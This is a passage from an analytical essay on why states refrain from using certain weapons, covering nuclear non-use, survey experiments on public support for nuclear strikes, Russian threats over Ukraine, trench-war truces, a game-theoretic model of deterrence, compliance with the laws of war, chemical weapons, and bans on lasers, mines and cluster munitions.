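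The records support Paul's explanation for some presidents and Tannenwald's for others. Eisenhower's council weighed the drawbacks and approved a plan. McNamara and Cohen's audience behaved more like people under a taboo. The Gulf War fits both explanations, because leaders did not need the weapon.

Tannenwald's test is also fairly easy for the taboo explanation to pass. It mainly compares that explanation with the view that norms had no influence at all, which a few candid remarks by Dulles are enough to refute. Scholars who explain behaviour by rational interest have a better reply, which Tannenwald later set out. Nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and no defence against them works, so states have good reason to want a simple convention against using them. "No nuclear weapons" is a focal point much like "no gas". On this view, officials could talk about the convention as sacred and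 still be following their interests. Yet American governments resisted a legal ban on first use, and some tried to weaken the norm, which is odd if it served their interests.

### What the public would accept

If presidents feared public opinion, were they right to? Americans' approval of the Hiroshima bombing has fallen since 1945, which could mean that a taboo has spread. But CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2016), the announcement of a talk at Stanford's security centre, points out that ordinary polls do not ask people to choose between the bomb and an invasion.

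Several researchers have invented situations in which nuclear weapons would help. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) had Americans read a story about terrorists working on a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and both would kill the same number of civilians. The estimated chance of success varied between groups of respondents. When both attacks had a 90 per cent chance, 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one, compared with 51 per cent when the conventional attack had only a 45 per cent chance.

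The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cares mostly about whether they work. Four in five people rejected the nuclear attack when it offered no advantage, and nearly half still rejected it when it was twice as likely to stop terrorists from getting a nuclear bomb. These figures can also be read as evidence of a real aversion, though not one strong enough to be a taboo.

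Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, surveyed people about a modern version of the choice America faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. An American invasion then stalls. The president can march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad, which would kill 100,000 civilians, to shock Iran into surrender. About 60 per cent of respondents approved of the bombing, Sagan told a Harvard audience (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Approval was about the same among people who read that the bomb would kill two million. Support remained considerable when respondents could choose a diplomatic settlement instead. People who favoured the death penalty for murder were more likely to approve of the bombing, so some of the support may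 have come from a wish to punish Iran as well as to save soldiers.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who was repeating the Iran study, rejected its conclusion in *Americans “Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians”?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019). *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), which she wrote with Alexander Montgomery, found that respondents became less willing to bomb the city when the survey prompted them to think about the ethics and law of killing civilians. A real president would hear those arguments from lawyers, allies and newspapers, so the original survey may have left out part of what makes a norm work. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more generally that hypothetical scenarios lack the political stakes and context of a real decision.

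*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a later series of survey experiments, begun in 2019, on variations of the Iran story. The researchers found no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war. Responses varied with context, habits of thought and personal differences, and the researchers warn against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would avoid nuclear use.

### From voters to presidents

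Surveys of this kind are good evidence about whether a president who used nuclear weapons could find public support at home. They suggest that he often could, at least at first, which weakens the idea that voters would reliably stop him. But Dulles and Nixon held back because of what they believed about public opinion, and those beliefs may have been wrong. Nixon also faced large street protests, which a determined minority can stage even if most people would have accepted the bombing.

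Foreign opinion is a separate constraint. Schwartz (2024) quotes an American planning paper from early in the Cold War, which predicted that the public at home would rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that many more people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that such a war was just. A president who needs foreign bases and allied troops cannot ignore such doubts, even if the public at home supports him.

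Surveys are a weaker guide to how leaders would choose. Respondents spend a few minutes on the problem and have to accept the scenario's estimates. A president would wonder whether the bomb would end the war, as the Joint Chiefs did during the Korean War. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the military chiefs in the Iran scenario give no advice, whereas real foreign policy experts would probably speak out against the attack. It also quotes Sagan's warning against applying the results directly to North Korea, which could retaliate.

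*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of Cold War games in which American officials and officers played out crises. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, more so than surveys of the public would suggest. The stakes were not real, but the players had to argue their case in front of colleagues and deal with an opponent who could respond, so the games were closer to a cabinet meeting than an online questionnaire is. However, the decision in the United States rests with the president alone, and an average taken over many officials may be a poor guide to what a president will do.

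The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Their opening attack used conventional weapons such as Tomahawk missiles. Because they had these weapons, the two governments did not face the choice described in the survey, between using the bomb and advancing on the ground with very heavy casualties.

### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine has been a longer test. Russia has had serious setbacks against an enemy without nuclear weapons. When President Putin announced the invasion in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes how quickly other countries objected. The United Nations General Assembly deplored the order, and Russian officials began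 to deny any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. They pointed to Russia's 2014 doctrine, which allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the state's existence was in danger.

The most dangerous period was probably the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were retreating. Russia annexed the Ukrainian regions it partly held and promised to defend them with all available means. China and India spoke out against nuclear use, and in November the G20, a group of large economies, declared that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Podvig concludes from this episode that nuclear weapons are essentially unusable. His conclusion goes further than the evidence, since he accepts that nobody knows whether Russia was seriously considering using them.

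Other explanations fit Russia's nuclear restraint in Ukraine just as well. The United States warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, so Moscow had reason to fear retaliation even though Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. Ukrainian troops were also spread along a very long front, which made them poor targets. Podvig adds that Russia's nuclear threats did not work as coercion, but Western governments withheld some weapons from Ukraine for fear of escalation, so the threats may have partly worked.

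In August 2024, Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. That November, it widened its nuclear doctrine to cover conventional attacks that create "a critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The change made nuclear use easier to justify, but it also showed that the government wanted a rule it could cite.

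Two years later Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that Ukraine and the West had already created situations in which the doctrine permitted nuclear use. But he said Moscow had so far seen no "direct necessity" for it, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an American institute's report. The institute considers Medvedev's frequent threats a means of scaring the West. Taken at face value, though, his reason for restraint was that Russia did not need the weapon, and he did not suggest that using it would be wrong.

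### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that this left the two largest arsenals without a formal monitoring system for the first time in decades. Each side now finds it harder to know what the other has, and such uncertainty can make a crisis more dangerous. The treaty limited how many weapons each side could deploy but did not restrict their use, so its end did not break the record of non-use.

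*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither Russia nor the United States would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has been reluctant to join because its arsenal is much smaller (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). At the end of September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

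That same week Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO tried to cut off Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Putin endorsed the warning on 1 October but did not say which weapons Russia would use, according to ABC News' *Putin warns of using 'all weapons' in its arsenal* (2026). NATO denied any such plan and condemned the threat. In the same appearance Putin said it was essential that weapons of mass destruction never be used, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026). *Путин* (2026), in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that he also said nobody could be sure they never would be, and compared them to the gun on the wall that has to go off. A clash over Kaliningrad would test deterrence more than the norm against using nuclear weapons, because NATO has nuclear weapons of its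 own.

In November, Putin, President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state agency Sputnik. A week later Jared Kushner, Trump's envoy, said that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons" against Ukraine, and praised his restraint. *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO* (Lemon, 2026) quotes the remark alongside a new Russian warning of nuclear war. If Kushner's account is accurate, Russia gave its restraint as an assurance during negotiations and the American side received it as a concession, which would have been unnecessary if both governments fully shared a taboo against using nuclear weapons.

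## Fear of retaliation: the theory and the record of war

The assurance Kushner described is a bargain about how to fight a war. Most such bargains are tacit, because governments at war rarely talk and have little reason to believe each other. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains how enemies can still reach one. Each side has to guess which limit the other will keep, knowing that the other is guessing too. Their guesses can match if one limit stands out as a focal point.

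Schelling's example of such a limit on the ground is a river. A retreating army can stop at a river, and the enemy will expect it to make a stand there. If it retreats past the river, nobody has any reason to expect it to stop at one field rather than the next. A complete ban on gas is a similarly clear limit, because any gas shell breaches it. Two enemies could in theory agree to use gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might be fairer than a ban. But if gas is allowed only against soldiers and a gas shell lands beside a village, the other side has to decide whether the gunners missed, broke the rule or understood it differently. For the same reason, it was easier in Korea to use no atomic weapons than to agree on a maximum size for them.

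Schelling accepts that a conspicuous limit may favour one side. The disadvantaged side may still keep to it, because there may be no time to find another if it fails. He also suggests that moral standards and public opinion may work partly by drawing everyone's attention to the same limit. If so, norms have some of the effect historians credit to them because they make reciprocity easier.

He returned to gas in *Arms and Influence*, which the blog Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that the understanding not to use gas in 1939–1945 was "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use", and that the Geneva Protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose. The United States had not joined it, but there was no time to negotiate anything else.

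Schelling's theory is better at predicting where a limit will lie than whether there will be one, as he acknowledges. He adds that governments may refuse to discuss limits in advance because the enemy may be afraid to start a war that looks certain to escalate out of control.

### Truces in the trenches

Soldiers on the Western Front tacitly limited the fighting in 1914–1918, though their generals opposed this. In quiet sectors, German soldiers walked about within rifle range and the British did not shoot at them. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) analyses these truces using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. His evidence comes from the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who read diaries and letters from nearly all 57 British divisions.

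Axelrod treats two battalions facing each other as players who repeatedly choose whether to shoot to kill. He argues that killing enemy soldiers would help a battalion if the generals later ordered a big battle, so its best result was to shoot while the enemy held back. He ranks mutual restraint second, mutual shooting third, and holding back while the enemy shoots last. Game theorists call this ranking a prisoner's dilemma. Each battalion does better by shooting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither shot. In a single encounter, both would shoot. But these battalions stayed opposite each other for long periods, so each could make its restraint depend on the other's. When a battalion left the line, its men told their replacements what they had worked out with the enemy.

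The soldiers made sure the enemy knew they could hit back. To show their accuracy, German snipers fired at spots on cottage walls until they had cut a hole. A British officer wrote that his men used rifle grenades only when the Germans got noisy, because three came back for every one they fired. The artillery was harder to restrain because the gunners were less exposed to retaliation and had less reason to keep the peace, so the infantry took care to stay on good terms with the artillery's forward observers.

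Headquarters could not stop the truces as long as it could not tell who was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land. The truces broke down when headquarters ordered raids on enemy trenches. Raids were hard to fake because they produced either prisoners or casualties, and each one provoked revenge.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, writing on Good Authority, objects that the soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because not shooting was immediately safer for them and their commanders had to manipulate them into fighting. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in 1986. If they are right, T was lower than R and the truces needed no threat about the future. The generals' difficulty in getting men to shoot supports this view, but the snipers' displays suggest that soldiers thought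 the enemy might be tempted to shoot. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, also finds a problem with tit for tat, Axelrod's best-known strategy, which copies the other side's last move. Two armies following it would keep retaliating forever after one stray shot, but in the trenches retaliation usually died down.

The truces are a better guide to how conditional restraint works than to how governments decide. A soldier who broke a truce might be killed in retaliation that afternoon, but the Allied high command saw equal losses on both sides as a net gain because it expected Germany to run out of men first.

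### When restraint pays

We can use T, R and P to work out how likely detection must be for a government to gain by keeping a limit. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight the government gives to the next period compared with the present one. Let q be the chance that the enemy detects a breach. Assume that once the enemy detects a breach, both sides use the weapon from then on.

If both sides always hold back, each gets R now, dR for the next period, d²R for the one after that, and so on. This adds up to R/(1 − d).

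A government that breaks the limit once gets T now. If the enemy detects the breach, it gets P in every later period, and if not, it goes back to getting R. The expected total is

T + d[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − d).

Restraint pays when R/(1 − d) is at least as large as this. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives

R ≥ (1 − d)T + dR − dq(R − P).

Taking dR from both sides and rearranging gives

dq(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R),

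and dividing by (1 − d)(R − P) gives the condition

dq/(1 − d) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The right-hand side compares the one-time gain from a breach with the loss in each later period if restraint ends. The left-hand side grows as detection becomes more likely and as the government cares more about the future. The same condition applies to a government that plans to cheat every period until the enemy catches it.

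Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. A breach then gains the government 2 once, and the loss of restraint lowers its payoff by 2 per period, so the right-hand side is 1. At d = 0.9 the left-hand side is 9q, so a detection chance of about 0.11 is enough to keep the government to the limit. At d = 0.6 the left-hand side is 1.5q, so the chance must be at least about 0.67. Below d = 0.5, even certain detection is not enough.

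A government may give the future little weight because it expects the war to end soon or expects to fall, as Germany's leaders did in 1945. The threat of retaliation then deters it less. Slow retaliation has the same effect. If the enemy needs six months to make gas shells, the side that uses gas first is punished later and gains more in the meantime.

The condition also depends heavily on how much harm the enemy's reply does. A weak reply leaves P close to R. The table gives the lowest chance of detection that sustains restraint when T = 5 and R = 3.

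| Weight on the next period (d) | Strong reply (P = 1) | Weak reply (P = 2) | Almost no reply (P = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | impossible |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 | impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | impossible | impossible |

A victim that cannot hit back cannot even bring the attacker down to R. The attacker goes on getting something close to T, so on these assumptions it never gains by restraint, however certain detection is. It can gain by restraint only if someone else, such as an ally of the victim, imposes the penalty, or if it has reasons of its own that make T smaller.

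Morrow (2016), a political scientist, describes a case in which the victim could reply but would rather not. Soldiers may prefer a small risk of an occasional gas attack to a battlefield where both sides use gas regularly. Being attacked without replying (S) is then better for them than mutual use (P), so the threat to retaliate is hard to believe. One side may keep following the rule while some soldiers on the other side break it.

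Ending restraint for good after one breach is a harsh rule, and the armies of 1939–1945 did not follow it when they played down gas accidents. Restraint is more likely to survive mistakes under a more forgiving rule, but the penalty is smaller, so detection has to be more likely. In law, the reservations to the Geneva Protocol came close to the harsh rule. The right to retaliate gives each side in this game a reason to keep its promise, though Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* calls that right a poison pill.

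Restraint can last when this condition holds, but the condition does not guarantee that restraint will begin. If each side expects the other to use gas from the first day, each does best by using it too, and both expectations come true. In 1915, for example, Germany feared that France would use gas first.

### Ninety years of wars

Treaties might help by changing what each side expects. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, tests this on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He and Hyeran Jo split each war into pairs of enemies and judged how each side treated the other on nine issues, including gas, bombing, prisoners and civilians. Each judgment covers a whole war, such as France's treatment of German prisoners from 1914 to 1918. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the rules for making these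 judgments.

Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance and 32 per cent high compliance, with only minor or infrequent breaches. Another 21 per cent showed low compliance, and in 6 per cent the side largely ignored the rules. Armies kept the rules on chemical and biological weapons best, followed by those on ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded and prisoners, in that order. Compliance was worst for the rules on the treatment of civilians.

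Morrow explains this order by how easily one soldier can break each rule. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or a civilian, and the enemy cannot easily tell whether he was ordered to. Soldiers can fire gas shells only after the command has issued them, so a gas attack shows a government's intentions more clearly. This makes retaliation easier to target and accidents less likely to set off repeated reprisals.

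His explanation fits Schelling's argument about simple lines, but the figures make the ban on gas look more effective than it was. Morrow and Jo assumed that any country could have made chemical weapons, and they recorded full compliance when specialist histories mentioned no use. A poor country with no gas and no plans to get any therefore counts as obeying the ban, although it is not showing restraint.

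The evidence for reciprocity is stronger. In more than 90 per cent of cases the two enemies were no more than one step apart on the four-step scale. Morrow estimates that after one side's first breach, the chance of a breach by the other was over 40 per cent by the next day and nearly five in six within five days. He points out that the second breach need not have been retaliation. Two armies that both begin taking prisoners in the same battle may start mistreating them in the same week for reasons of their own.

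Ratification mattered most when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty. Each then responded 28 to 162 per cent more strongly to the other's breaches, depending on the comparison, and full compliance was somewhat more common. A country's own ratification made a difference to democracies but not to other governments. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), an earlier article by Morrow, reports the same pattern. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because they carried out most of the big bombing campaigns and no treaty on bombing ever came into force. Morrow takes this as evidence against the view that democracies keep the rules out of general moral restraint. However, democracies may have chosen to ratify the treaties they already meant to keep, in which case ratification revealed their intentions without changing them.

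About 4 per cent of Western soldiers captured by Germany in the Second World War died in its prison camps, compared with 57 per cent of captured Soviet soldiers, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi leaders also regarded Slavs as inferior and planned to starve millions of them, so the missing ratification can explain only part of the difference.

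Morrow also looked at governments that broke a rule unexpectedly early. In at least eleven of some seventeen cases, he judged that breaking it favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated. One is Japan's use of gas in China, which had no gas of its own. He also discusses the American submarine campaign against Japan, which is hard to explain by the US Navy's culture. American supply ships in the Pacific were also vulnerable to submarines, but Japan didn't use its submarines against Allied shipping. The Americans therefore lost little by breaking the rule, although they could hardly have been sure of that in December 1941.

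Morrow found few pairs of opponents in which one side kept a rule well while the other broke it badly and often. In most of those, the side that kept the rule lacked the means to retaliate. Only seven cases looked like a real decision not to retaliate, and all seven concerned the enemy's wounded.

Relative power had little effect on compliance, which is surprising if armies hold back only from enemies who can hurt them. But overall power may be a poor measure of a country's ability to retaliate. A weak country can mistreat prisoners as easily as a strong one, and a strong one may have no gas ready. Chilton raises a more serious doubt about whether the results apply today. Almost every country has now ratified the main treaties, so an enemy can no longer learn much from whether a country has ratified them, and most recent wars have been civil wars, which Morrow left out.

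### Gas since 1980

Iraq used mustard gas against Iran in 1983, about three years into their war. Iran was gaining ground, but the fighting was still close to the border, so Morrow doesn't count Iraq as a country on the edge of defeat. Iran had no gas to retaliate with. Gas was also unusually effective against Iran's infantry, which often attacked in large numbers with little protection. Iraq later gassed Kurdish civilians on its own territory, including the people of Halabja in 1988, who were even less able to retaliate.

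Outsiders could have punished Iraq for using gas, but Price notes that the Reagan administration largely played it down. Iraq never admitted using gas. In an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, Price contrasts this with Germany in the First World War, which eventually defended gas as more humane than bayonets and shells. Iraq's denials did not protect the people it was gassing, but Price thinks they helped to confirm that gas was unacceptable.

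In 1991 the same Iraqi government fought the American-led coalition and did not use gas, although it still had plenty. This is close to an ideal test of whether fear of retaliation prevents use, because one government faced two enemies with very different means of retaliation. President Bush had privately ruled out a nuclear response, but Iraq's leaders did not know that, and the coalition could also have marched on Baghdad. The comparison is imperfect because coalition troops had good masks and suits and moved fast, so gas would have achieved less than it had against Iran.

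Other governments in the region have also used chemical weapons on people who could not respond in kind. CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East* reports that Egypt carried out around 40 chemical attacks in Yemen in the 1960s, some on royalist fighters sheltering in caves, and that Libya later used gas in Chad. War on the Rocks attributes colonial cases, such as Spain's use of mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s, to contempt for the victims. Contempt and impunity often occur together, but Egypt and Iraq did not need a theory of racial inferiority to gas people who could not retaliate.

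Syria had long justified its stock of gas as a deterrent against Israel. During the civil war it used the gas on rebels and on civilians in rebel areas, but not on Israel, even though Israel repeatedly bombed targets in Syria. In August 2013 a nerve gas attack killed many people near Damascus, and President Obama threatened to respond with force. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and handed over the stock it had declared.

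The threat had some effect, but chemical attacks continued, first with chlorine and then again with nerve gas. American missiles hit a Syrian air base in April 2017. A year later, after another attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed several sites. Neither response restored restraint. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) describes the enforcement as inconsistent. A government fighting for survival could easily accept occasional missile strikes, which corresponds to a P only a little below R.

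Detection was also a problem, because outsiders deciding whether to retaliate need to know not only that gas was used but who used it. The Dutch research institute Clingendael (2018) compared several organisations' lists of chemical incidents in Syria and noted that the warring parties accused each other of gas attacks to discredit their opponents or draw in foreign powers. It argued that international support for retaliatory bombing depended on stronger independent investigations.

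Price mainly objects that the retaliation theory cannot explain the many wars in which a side with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none. For example, the United States used no mustard or nerve gas in Vietnam, although it did not join the Geneva Protocol until 1975 and the Vietnamese communists could not have replied in kind. A norm explains such cases better than fear of retaliation does. But gas would have been of little use in many of these wars, so the number of cases overstates the evidence for the norm explanation.

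In Ukraine, Russia has broken the ban on chemical weapons against an enemy that could retaliate, at least in a limited way. Tra i Leoni's *Normalising the Unthinkable* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Security Service has counted more than 10,000 Russian chemical attacks since the full-scale invasion of 2022. That count comes from one of the warring parties, but in November 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported finding CS, a tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench near the front. It did not say who had used it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS but bans its use as a method of warfare. The gas can drive soldiers out of a trench into the open, where ordinary weapons kill them.

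Any country with a police force can get tear gas, so Ukraine could answer these attacks in kind. It may hold back because it depends on governments that would object, or because it would gain little if both sides used tear gas. Either way, Russia has faced little penalty. Using tear gas also weakens the simple line that Schelling considered so important. Once one side uses it, "no gas" becomes "no deadly gas", and the enemy has to judge which agents and which doses count as deadly. The United States has accused Russia of going beyond tear gas and also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

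## Bans on lasers, mines and cluster munitions, and what surveys of bans find

Governments usually ban a weapon after seeing what it does in war, as they did with gas in 1925. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a rare exception that came before anyone had used them in war, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*. Sweden and the ICRC began pressing for the ban in the 1980s, arguing that permanent blindness was a worse injury than is needed to put a soldier out of action. By the early 1990s, lasers were becoming good enough to destroy soldiers' eyesight on the battlefield. After the United States dropped its opposition in 1995, governments added the ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons.

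The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, even if they also have other purposes. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy for a short time. Accidentally blinding someone with one of these lasers does not break the ban.

Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no army had fielded a blinding laser, although many could have built one. They think such a laser would have military value, but note that a dazzler has much the same effect on the battlefield. An army with dazzlers and rifles would gain little from blinding people for life. In the terms of the earlier calculation, T is barely larger than R, so a slight fear of retaliation or a mild dislike of the weapon would be enough to sustain restraint. The ban has held, but armies have given up little by keeping it. Soldiers blinded by a laser would have no way of knowing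 whether its designers had meant it to blind. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that if lasers with other purposes accidentally blinded many soldiers in a future war, armies would soon start blinding people deliberately.

### Two bans made without the great powers

Anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, were much harder to ban because armies had relied on them for decades. The CCW's first rules on mines, from 1980, only regulated their use. Armies could lay mines in or near towns only if there was an enemy military target nearby or they marked or fenced the minefield. Many armies ignored the rules, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. According to Scharre and Lamberth, there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s.

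In 1992 six non-governmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Only 14 countries supported a ban at a CCW conference in 1995, and any country that opposed it could block it because the CCW decides by consensus. At the end of a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the organisers deliberately avoided the United Nations' consensus bodies and relied on small and middle powers working with campaigners. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Its members may not use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, and must destroy their stocks within four years.

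A cluster munition scatters small bomblets over a wide area. With many common types, 5 to 15 per cent of the bomblets fail to explode, and these can kill civilians years later. American and British aircraft reportedly dropped 380,000 bomblets in the Kosovo war of 1999, so even a 5 per cent failure rate would have left 19,000 unexploded. In 2007 a group of governments frustrated with the CCW began separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. Wan and colleagues list four ways these talks differed from the CCW: the governments committed to a shared goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaigners. In 2008, 94 countries signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

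Members of both treaties promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, which is as simple a focal point as "no gas". The exceptions are in the definitions. The mine ban does not cover mines that a vehicle sets off, even if they also explode when someone tries to remove them. The cluster ban exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet is fairly heavy, seeks out a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. Australia secured a definition that let it keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank bomblets. Scharre and Lamberth admire this drafting because it keeps the public promise simple. It also made the promise easier for governments to accept, since they could keep some of the versions they most wanted.

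The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The American government argued that it needed mines in Korea, but for years it acted much like a member of the mine ban. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that during that time the United States used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and paid more for mine clearance than any other country. The norm against mines seems to have influenced a country that had not joined the treaty. But American forces in those years also had little need for mines, because they usually had overwhelming air power and were seldom defending ground.

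### Ukraine and the withdrawals

Russia has used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Ukraine has joined the treaty banning them and Russia has not, which the Ukrainian foreign ministry says has given Russia an "asymmetric advantage". UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine has used mines too, some apparently laid by drones. Landmine Monitor (2025), the mine-ban campaign's annual survey, reports that the United States gave Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024, ending a 32-year US moratorium on exporting them.

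Both sides have also used cluster munitions, which neither had renounced. The users in 2025 were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which had signed the ban, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon/Israel* (2026) reports that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah fired cluster munitions into a town in northern Israel in March 2026. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no country that had signed the ban had used cluster munitions. This may not show that the ban restrained them, because governments that expected to need the weapons may have stayed out. Morrow's findings on ratification have the same problem.

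On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the ban on cluster munitions, arguing that it needed the weapon to defend itself against Russia. The same month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban because of the Russian threat, and in April Finland's prime minister said Finland intended to do the same.

The three Baltic countries gave formal notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Withdrawal takes six months, so the Baltic countries left on 27 December, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The treaty then had 162 members. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

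Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not release a country that is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and in December the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. That same month Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of defense, ordered a new policy that would lift the geographical limits on American mines and let commanders decide when to use mines that stop working after a time.

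Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. This figure partly reflects older wars. Nearly a quarter of the casualties were in Syria, where many people were returning home after the Assad government fell, according to *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

The mine ban's unconditional promise helps to stigmatise mines, but it makes no use of reciprocity. Unlike the Geneva Protocol with its reservations, the ban binds members whatever the enemy does, so a government that thinks it may need mines has to leave before the war starts. Even a right to retaliate in kind might not have kept these countries in the treaty, because mines mostly help the side holding ground, and Finland would want them on its border whether or not Russia used any.

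The withdrawals fit the usefulness explanation well. These governments gave up mines when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely and wanted them back when it seemed possible. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. The five that left gave notice and accepted public criticism instead of quietly breaking the rules, which suggests that the law still mattered to them.

### What the surveys find

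Several scholars have compared large numbers of bans to find out why some last. According to Watts, as summarised by Scharre and Lamberth, six qualities of a weapon affect how easily governments can restrict it. Weapons are hard to restrict if they are very effective, if armies already use them widely, or if they cause wounds military doctors know how to treat. Notoriety makes a weapon easier to restrict, while novelty can make it easier or harder. Powerful countries often try to restrict weapons that would disrupt the existing order, but they rarely succeed.

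Crootof lists eight factors that affect whether a weapons ban works. A ban is more likely to work if the weapon causes needless suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, has little proven military value, and does a job that other weapons can do. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, builds on an earlier one, and has public support, and if enough countries join, including those that make or use the weapon.

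Scharre and Lamberth group such factors under desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how horrible governments think a weapon is, weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armies can keep to it, whether each side can see what the others are doing, and how many countries have to agree. The submarine rules were desirable but not feasible by these measures. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter little. Without any formal agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided an arms race in neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing.

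Their table lists 44 cases, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions. The verdicts can be grouped as follows.

| Verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| Wholly or mostly successful | 26 |
| Some or mixed success | 3 |
| Collapsed, in some cases after years of success | 3 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

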